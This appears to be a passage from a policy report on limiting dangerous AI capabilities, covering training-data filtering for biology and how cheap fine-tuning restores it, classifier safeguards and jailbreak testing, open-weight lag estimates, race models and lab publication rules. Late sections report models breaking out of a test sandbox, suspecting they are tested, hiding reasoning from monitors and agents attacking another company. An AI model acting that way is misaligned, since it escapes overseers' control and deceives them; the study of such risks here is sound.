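| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

Before fine-tuning, the model was barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning on human viruses helped a lot with those 110 but only slightly with the other 12, where the difference from the bacteriophage copy was not statistically significant.

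Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies. None of the models had trained on that virus. The copy fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while an existing specialist tool scored 0.8. For this task at least, the recovered ability added little to what people could already do.

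Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, held back one species and fine-tuned Evo 2 on others in the same genus, a group of close relatives. After less than an hour on one high-end chip, the model predicted the missing species' DNA as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. When they held back a whole genus, fine-tuning on the rest of its family helped much less, and in one of two cases it made no significant difference. A filter that removes a dangerous species but leaves its close relatives therefore offers little protection.

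Wei and colleagues also measured how well Evo 2 ranked the effects of mutations in human viruses. After about 29 hours of fine-tuning on one chip, the correlation between its rankings and laboratory results rose from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included viruses. They got almost the same result without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple formula to Evo 2's internal calculations, so the model had apparently learned something relevant to viruses from the DNA of other organisms.

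Fine-tuning undid much of the filter's effect, but the ability it restored was small. A correlation of 0.16 is low, and ESM-2 is itself relatively poor at this task. Wei and colleagues said Evo 2's abilities were still limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes".

### Training the same model with and without viruses

These studies had no version of Evo 2 trained on the viruses, so they could not measure how much capability the exclusion had removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison using protein models based on ESM-2, trained with and without viral proteins at five sizes from eight million to three billion parameters.

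Filtering significantly reduced the ability to predict the effects of viral mutations only in the two largest models, lowering the correlation by 0.07 at 650 million parameters and 0.12 at three billion. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. Most of the loss in the largest model came from retroviruses, so filtering reduced performance much less on other viruses.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability. At the chip prices Maiwald and colleagues assumed, restoring the ability to predict viral sequences cost about $15 for the model with 650 million parameters and between $47 and $79 for the largest. Nobody has tested whether the cost keeps rising roughly in proportion to size up to 300 billion parameters. If it does, restoring the ability in a model that large would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which might deter a hobbyist but not a company.

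These prices don't include finding and preparing the data, though most of the relevant protein data is public. The tests measured how well the models predict viral proteins, which falls far short of being able to make a dangerous virus.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried filtering on models that read and write ordinary text. The team, from EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons but otherwise be as capable as an unfiltered model.

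The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms that an AI model has collected from papers on dangerous biology. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need another check and go straight into the training data. A small AI model then checks the rest and removes those it rates as likely to contain unwanted knowledge. This second stage keeps documents that mention pathogens for harmless reasons. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that the first had flagged, more than 8% of the total.

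The second stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, so a company that can afford to train a large model can easily afford to filter its data.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless facts related to biological weapons, using a public set of multiple-choice questions. Anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers would get 46% right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge or common sense.

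### How much further training the filter withstood

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that its internal processing of dangerous topics becomes scrambled.

| What someone does to the model | Circuit breaking | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes it on unrelated, harmless text | Soon fails | Holds |
| Fine-tunes it on text about biological threats | Fails much sooner than filtering | Resists for up to 10,000 steps |
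| Supplies the dangerous information in the prompt | Holds | Fails |
| Fine-tunes it and supplies the information | Fails | Fails |

The first row matters most for careless developers. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, but it won't restore the dangerous knowledge that filtering left out.

The 10,000 steps covered 305 million tokens. That was more fine-tuning than earlier studies of such safeguards had tried, but only about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens used to train each model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker with suitable documents and the skill to fine-tune a language model could now undo the filter for about $50 of computing. The filtering run would cost about $11,500 at similar chip prices, more than 200 times as much.

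O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false information about biological threats. This did not clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

### Information from a prompt or a search tool

Filtering's main limit is that a model can still use information left out of its training data if the prompt contains it. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A model connected to a search tool could find such passages itself.

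O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would probably add little. This argument is convincing when someone needs a single fact, but less so when they need help combining and explaining many sources. In the experiment Zhang describes, novices did far better with leading AI models than with internet search alone, but the experiment does not show how much of that advantage a filtered model would keep.

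Circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information in the prompt, so a developer could combine it with filtering. But the combination failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the model, as the last row of the table shows.

### Larger models and commercial developers

More precise filters can remove much more. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a history article includes a paragraph about the symptoms of a disease, the model can still learn from the rest.

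Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. On multiple-choice questions from medical exams, the filtered model scored close to chance. Both kinds of filtering worked better as models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found the same trend in language models with up to five billion parameters. Even the *Deep Ignorance* models are far smaller than gpt-oss-120b, so these results only suggest how well filtering would work on the models that leading companies release.

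Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, even though a model that knows nothing about a subject might be expected to be bad at recognising which requests to refuse.

Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford say that most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no leading developer had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. OpenAI filtered some biology text from gpt-oss's training data, but the fine-tuned model did well on some of OpenAI's worst-case biology tests. Without results from an unfiltered version of the same model, outsiders cannot tell how much the filtering helped.

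### Whom filtering stops

Filtering works best against people who lack data, skill or computing power. If someone downloads a filtered model and runs a tool to remove its refusals, the model still lacks the dangerous knowledge. A careless company that adapts the model for customer service keeps the protection without any effort, unless it gives the model access to dangerous documents or a search tool.

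Leaving out dangerous data does little to stop a well-funded developer, who can buy computing power, collect the missing data and hire people to fine-tune the model. Such a developer could also train its own model on unfiltered data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing biological AI models, warns that private or state-controlled datasets could give models abilities that outsiders cannot easily evaluate.

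A skilled person could also restore the missing knowledge and publish the new weights. Hobbyists already publish models whose refusals they have removed. To avoid helping such people, Black and colleagues withheld their code and some details of their method, and Maiwald and colleagues did not release their models or the data they had removed.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to dangerous data as well as to models. Their models needed data from a virus family to become good at predicting that family, so withholding such data could make it harder to recover the capability that filtering removed. Because so much of the data is already public, these controls would probably work best for new discoveries.

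### Vaccine research and fuller versions for vetted users

Filtering also makes a model less useful to people who fight disease. Black and colleagues note that making a model perform worse on viruses could slow vaccine design, where speed matters most during an outbreak.

A vaccine laboratory with the right data and staff could restore the ability that filtering removed as easily as an attacker could. Among legitimate users, filtering therefore mainly hurts those who lack these resources, such as a small clinic or a public-health office. It cannot block malicious users with equally little skill without also blocking these legitimate users.

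One proposal is to give vetted users a fuller version of the model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can delete that part before releasing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted users, without training two models.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that companies that keep their weights private could train a filtered model and let it consult a database of sensitive information only when a trusted user asks. This approach takes advantage of filtering's main weakness, which is that a model can use information it is given without having learned it in training.

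Both approaches are safest if the fuller version stays on the developer's own computers. If approved researchers receive its weights, a single leak could make them public, as happened with LLaMA. The developer also has to decide which researchers to trust, and a small laboratory in a poor country may find it harder to qualify than a well-known university.

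## Claude Mythos Preview: limiting access to gain time

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the general-purpose model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company first offered it to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Filtering the training data would probably not have removed the model's hacking ability. Anthropic attributes that ability to the model's general skill at understanding and changing complex programs, which many customers pay for.

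### Who could use it

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers.

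| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's own staff start using the model |
| 7 April | Glasswing's first partners get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces an expansion to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5 and Glasswing's partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both versions on the US government's orders |
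| 1 September | The public gets Fable 5.1 and vetted partners get Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | The public gets Fable 5.2 and vetted organisations get Mythos 5.2 |

The February date comes from *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog post that criticises the delay. 9to5Mac (2026) reported the June expansion and noted that each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

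Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check each request to Fable. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Mythos 5 did not restrict hacking requests in this way. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would keep the hacking restriction and drop the one on biology and chemistry.

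The public version's safety depends on its classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it probably cannot prevent every such jailbreak, so it tries to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them. It keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days, partly for this purpose.

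This caution inconveniences honest users. Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a classifier, but biologists were affected much more than the average user because most of their questions went to Opus 4.8. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Anthropic said the safeguards were as strong as before, though it made both measurements itself.

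Three days after the June launch, the US government issued an export-control order against both versions. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations with the government's approval, so Glasswing's foreign partners seem to have waited longer.

### Restricting an ability as well as a model

Restricting one model stops helping once an ordinary model catches up. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test in which models looked for 1,829 publicly known software flaws. Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% of them. Opus 5.5, from a cheaper class of models that anyone can buy, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Anthropic now restricts advanced hacking skills in any model that has them, so security teams also have to apply to use those of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5.

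Business customers who have not applied can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has repaired them. Because the product limits what customers can do with the model, Anthropic can reach more defenders than it could vet one at a time.

Many defenders need that help. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, warned Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government were especially exposed (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Skilled attackers once ignored many of them as not worth the effort, but AI reduces that effort. A small water company is unlikely to be an early Glasswing partner. When a partner repairs software the company uses, the company benefits only after it installs the repair.

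OpenAI has a similar policy. By June, it gave only vetted security researchers, government partners and companies unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In September, it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety rules. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capability. OpenAI had held back the larger GPT-2 models entirely, but companies can now sell most of a model's abilities to everyone and hold back the most dangerous ones, provided they don't release the weights.

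### How far open-weight models lag behind

Limiting access gains time until someone offers a similar model without the limits. That model will most likely be open-weight, so anyone will be able to remove its safeguards. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough guide to how long a restriction can work.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the lag by counting back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better.

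The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and used a generous test: the open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old, so on the stricter test it was still at least five months behind the leaders.

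Even six months may be an underestimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more specifically for the public tests. Laboratories also don't always release their best models, so a comparison can miss them. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for six weeks when the company announced it.

AISI tested hacking ability separately, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also tried the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI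 considers the network result weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks and no one was defending them.

AISI warns that its results do not apply to other abilities, such as those in biology, and do not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April, those two models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

Other estimates are roughly similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months for general ability, based on other organisations' data. The newest estimate for hacking is from October, when Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's results for GLM-5.3.

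| Source | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report* | General | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

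AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the lag grew during 2026. Distillation may have shortened all of these lags, but none of the estimates separates its effect from that of the developers' own research.

If the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's hacking ability between early August and early November 2026. It may take longer, given the size of the jump in April. In July, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on the exploit-building test where Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to The Decoder.

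### What defenders can do with the time

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. These defenders can look for flaws and repair them before attackers are able to find them.

One company can't guarantee defenders that time. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced that it would hold Mythos Preview back. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so attackers did not simply get a replacement for Mythos. But if OpenAI had been a less cautious developer, Anthropic's restriction would have given defenders about two weeks.

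Defenders also can't easily tell when they have done enough. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with successive Claude models throughout 2026. Brian Grinstead, one of its engineers, told Anthropic that each round had left fewer and subtler flaws. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. An attacker with a better model than the defender last used may therefore find flaws the defender missed.

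Repairs can even help attackers before users receive them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study of security repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned these repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Quick patches, which Shevlane and Dafoe counted as an advantage for defenders, help less if a cheap model can work out the flaw from a patch before users receive it.

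### Why a leading laboratory might want a lead

A lead over rival laboratories serves a different purpose by giving the leader time for its own safety work. This is why Bostrom worried in 2017 about openness on science, code and capabilities. Suppose a laboratory is close to building an AI system far more capable than people, and its nearest rival is a year behind. It can spend six months on tests, or choose a safer design that takes six months longer, and still finish first. If it has published its code and methods, the rival may be only two months behind, and either precaution would let the rival finish first.

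Bostrom still thought laboratories should let outsiders contribute to their safety work and examine their plans and goals, because this would help with safety without giving rivals as much help in building the system.

A lead makes safety work possible but does not guarantee it. The leader might use the lead to earn more money or get further ahead, and a careless leader with a long lead could be more dangerous than two careful laboratories with similar capabilities.

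### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) turned the same concern into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so the team with the highest value of *capability − safety* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with this probability:

*chance of disaster = 1 − winner's safety*

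The teams also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B has 1.2, both teams know this, and enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its total is 1.0. B can beat that with a safety level of just under 0.2. B would face a disaster about 80% of the time, but it prefers even a small chance of a safe victory to letting A win. A has to lower its safety to 0.3, which gives it a total of 1.2 that B cannot beat even if it takes no precautions.

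When both teams know each other's capabilities, the general result is:

*leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1*

| A's lead over B | Enmity | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

If A publishes a method that raises B's capability from 1.2 to 1.4, A's lead falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90% when enmity is 1, and from 40% to 80% when enmity is 0.5. A still wins in every row, but the risk rises because A takes fewer precautions.

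These percentages follow from invented capabilities and are not forecasts. In the model, though, reducing hostility can be as useful as keeping a lead, since halving enmity doubles the safety that A can maintain. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

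### When it is dangerous to know a rival's strength

That finding would be a reason not to publish even a model's test scores, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that the finding depends on two unrealistic assumptions. One is that the more capable team always wins. In practice, luck matters too, and a team that is behind may make a discovery the leader has missed.

They therefore add a measure of how decisive the race is. At zero, both teams have the same chance of winning whatever they do. As it rises, the more capable team becomes more likely to win. A standard formula for contests shows why this affects safety, though they may not use it in exactly this form:

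*A's chance of winning = A^d ÷ (A^d + B^d)*

Here *A* and *B* are the teams' effective strengths and *d* is decisiveness. Suppose the teams are equally strong, and team A could become 20% stronger by skipping its safety tests.

| Decisiveness (*d*) | A's chance if it tests | A's chance if it skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 5 | 50% | 71% |
| 20 | 50% | 97% |

In the first row, A would have to accept a higher risk of disaster to raise its chance of winning by five percentage points. In the last row, skipping the tests almost guarantees a win, and B has the same temptation.

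Emery-Xu and his colleagues find that when luck matters enough, the race is safe whatever the teams know. As luck matters less, the race is at first most dangerous when each team knows only its own capability, since a team may wrongly believe it is behind and cut corners to catch up. Public knowledge of capabilities becomes the most dangerous only when luck matters very little, because two teams that know they are close then have a strong reason to take risks.

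The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's precautions affect the overall risk. A weaker team then becomes more careful because its choices matter even if it loses. But each team gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so each is tempted to leave them to the other, just as countries are tempted to leave cutting carbon emissions to others. This temptation has the stronger effect, so the expected risk rises. In that situation, they suggest focusing on the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

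Nobody has measured how decisive the race to build advanced AI is. The short gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggests that a small lead is not yet very decisive, but someone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly would say that a lead of a few months could later decide the outcome. Emery-Xu and his colleagues note that leading laboratories have published their results for years and still invest in safety, contrary to what the earlier model predicts. They also caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

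### Revealing an ability without handing it over

Rivals can learn how strong a laboratory is from its test scores, and they can use its code, its weights or its model's answers to become stronger themselves. The research on information in races is mainly about rivals learning each other's strength. Bostrom's concern about a shrinking lead applies more to releases that help rivals catch up.

In April, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page model card describing what Mythos Preview could do. It had never before published a model card for a model it wasn't selling to the public. Governments and software companies could learn about the capabilities that were coming, but they couldn't use the model unless Anthropic gave them access.

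Describing an ability still gives rivals useful information. GPT-3's history suggests that knowing an approach works can save them months, and OpenAI's graphs for o1 showed competitors where to use their computing power. The Mythos announcement may have revealed less, because other laboratories were already working on models that could write and test software. Meserole argues that nobody should have been surprised. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best models would score 87% on a well-known software-engineering test a year later. Several leading models then scored about 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%.

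AISI's account of an unusually large jump doesn't necessarily contradict this. The forecast was about repairing ordinary bugs, whereas AISI tested attacks, and steady progress in one skill can suddenly make a longer task possible. If Meserole is right about the general trend, Anthropic's rivals could have predicted most of what they learned from the announcement. Policymakers may have learned more, since Meserole found that they knew relatively little about how fast these abilities were improving.

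### Safety rules that depend on competitors

In the race model, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. Some laboratories' written safety rules allow for something similar.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has said that the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These terms may not last, because Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test.

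Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a comparable clause. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's model would then add little risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. A new version of the policy took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

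OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic's condition is easier to meet, since a rival only has to be close behind. Under either provision, a careful laboratory that publishes a method that helps a careless company catch up may also weaken its own commitment to pause, even if that company never causes any harm itself.

These conditions have a reasonable purpose, since a laboratory that stops while less cautious rivals continue may give up its influence without making anyone safer. But the laboratory itself judges how close its rivals are and how dangerous their systems have become, and it has a commercial interest in what it concludes. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment would at least let outsiders challenge that judgement.

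### The case against holding back

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that keeping a model from the public can be worse than releasing it. Laboratories use their newest models to help build the next ones. If an internal model has harmful goals, or serves only a few people's interests, it might pass those goals on to a more powerful successor before the public sees either. Testing the successor just before release could then be too late, because the successor might be able to hide the problem or persuade people to release it anyway.

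Delay would also let the laboratory get further ahead of everyone else. Outside researchers would have only older models to study, and governments would be slower to understand what was coming. A few companies and officials would have abilities that nobody else could use or check. Bostrom also saw an advantage in openness because it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore recommends delaying public release only if the laboratory also slows its development and internal use of AI. By that standard, Anthropic was wrong to limit access to Mythos Preview while its own staff kept using the model.

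A programme like Glasswing only partly addresses this criticism. It lets some outsiders use the model and tell others what they learn. But the blog post's author expects limited access to provide few of the benefits of full release, partly because people understand a technology better by using it themselves than by reading a long model card.

There is some evidence that unreleased models can be dangerous inside the laboratory, where limiting the number of customers offers no protection. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks could only be solved by breaking out. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The improvement is encouraging, but Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent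 Claude models that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour elsewhere harder for Anthropic to predict.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous...* describes similar concerns among the companies' staff. It repeats an Axios report, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or misled the people monitoring them. Outsiders can't check these accounts. But Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began inside a test.

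Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during that attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both arguments depend on who can adapt fastest, so Delangue's is strongest for a technology company with skilled staff, and Papadatos's for the small operators Meserole was worried about.

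The blog post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, which was Anthropic's main reason for it. The dispute is partly about which danger matters most. People have good reason to support the restriction if they mainly fear a wave of cyberattacks next month, and to oppose it if they mainly fear what a laboratory might build in secret next year.

The author also concedes that public release helps rivals, who can use the model in their own research or train on its answers, and that this is plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release. One possible compromise, which Anthropic has begun to attempt, is to release the model but block its use for advanced AI research. The public could then see what the model can do, and other developers would get less help from it. But much of the work of building an AI model is ordinary programming, so a filter strict enough to hinder a rival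 could also hinder many other customers.

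## Google DeepMind and OpenAI: rules on which papers come out

Rivals also learn from a laboratory's papers, whose effects are harder to test in advance than a model's. OpenAI could fine-tune gpt-oss and measure how dangerous it became, while a laboratory that wants to publish a training method can only estimate who will use it and what they will build. For years, the largest laboratories published most such work anyway, but they have become more selective since 2023.

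### How Google and OpenAI became more selective

Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, he told his staff to stop sharing their work with outsiders for the time being, according to a *Washington Post* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Researchers could now publish a result only after Google had had a chance to use it in its products. FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* says Google made the change partly because it was concerned that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

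OpenAI released GPT-4 a month later. It had described GPT-3's design and settings in detail, but its GPT-4 report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. In the report, quoted on downes.ca, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, because AI would eventually become too powerful for open release to make sense. However, Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy* reports that he described staying ahead of competitors as the main priority at first.

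In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, making some papers wait six months and requiring researchers to get several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers also said DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

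It is unclear which of these rules still applied in 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have published their current rules on papers. Staff and former staff have described a growing number of approvals at OpenAI and a general preference for publishing at Anthropic, but not which papers each company would delay or for how long.

Outsiders know about DeepMind's rules mainly because its scientists talked to reporters, and some of those scientists have contracts that discourage criticism. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that DeepMind researchers in Britain protested in autumn 2026 against a clause that barred them from ever criticising Google. A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google has since dropped the lifetime restriction for new employees,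 but existing contracts have not changed.

### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

Withholding a paper keeps it from careless developers whether the company does so for profit or for safety. But the motive affects which papers the company holds back and when it releases them. A company that mainly wants to protect its products might publish a dangerous method that has no commercial value and keep a harmless, profitable one secret.

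Outsiders could look for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | If safety is the main reason | If competition is the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which papers the company delays | Those that make dangerous abilities easier to build | Those that would improve a rival's products |
| When the delay ends | When safeguards are ready | When the company has launched its own product |
| Who sees the work early | Outside safety researchers | Nobody outside the company |
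| Unflattering test results | The company publishes them | The company holds them back |

Google's 2023 rule looks commercial because the delay depended on its products. Holding back poor results for its own models would protect Google's reputation but wouldn't make those models safer. DeepMind's motive is less clear for the papers about OpenAI's weaknesses. It might have wanted to avoid showing attackers how to exploit a flaw, or to avoid a public quarrel with a competitor.

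The evidence on why OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4 is mixed. Sutskever said OpenAI shared information with academic and research institutions to help develop safeguards, which fits a concern for safety. But it withheld almost every technical detail, including many that would have helped competitors. FOX Business also points out that companies may fear lawsuits over copyrighted training data, which would be a reason to withhold information about the data regardless of safety or competition.

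The companies' own records would provide better evidence. If reviewers wrote down their reason for each delay at the time, an outside auditor could later check whether the delayed papers had anything dangerous in common and whether the company released them once that danger had passed.

### What outsiders lose

Companies' papers have a large influence on the rest of the field. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. After dividing credit for jointly written papers, they attributed 1,527 papers to the companies and 3,578 to the universities. The companies' papers still had more citations, about 120,000 compared with about 79,000 for the universities' papers.

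Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that these institutions published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They think competition and DeepMind's shift from pure research to developing Google's Gemini models may partly explain the fall. It came before the *Financial Times* report, so it isn't evidence of the six-month delay's effect, though the rules may have been in place before the report.

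The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for subjects where deployed AI could do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' addressed any of them. Six company papers covered behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery. Neither group had published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

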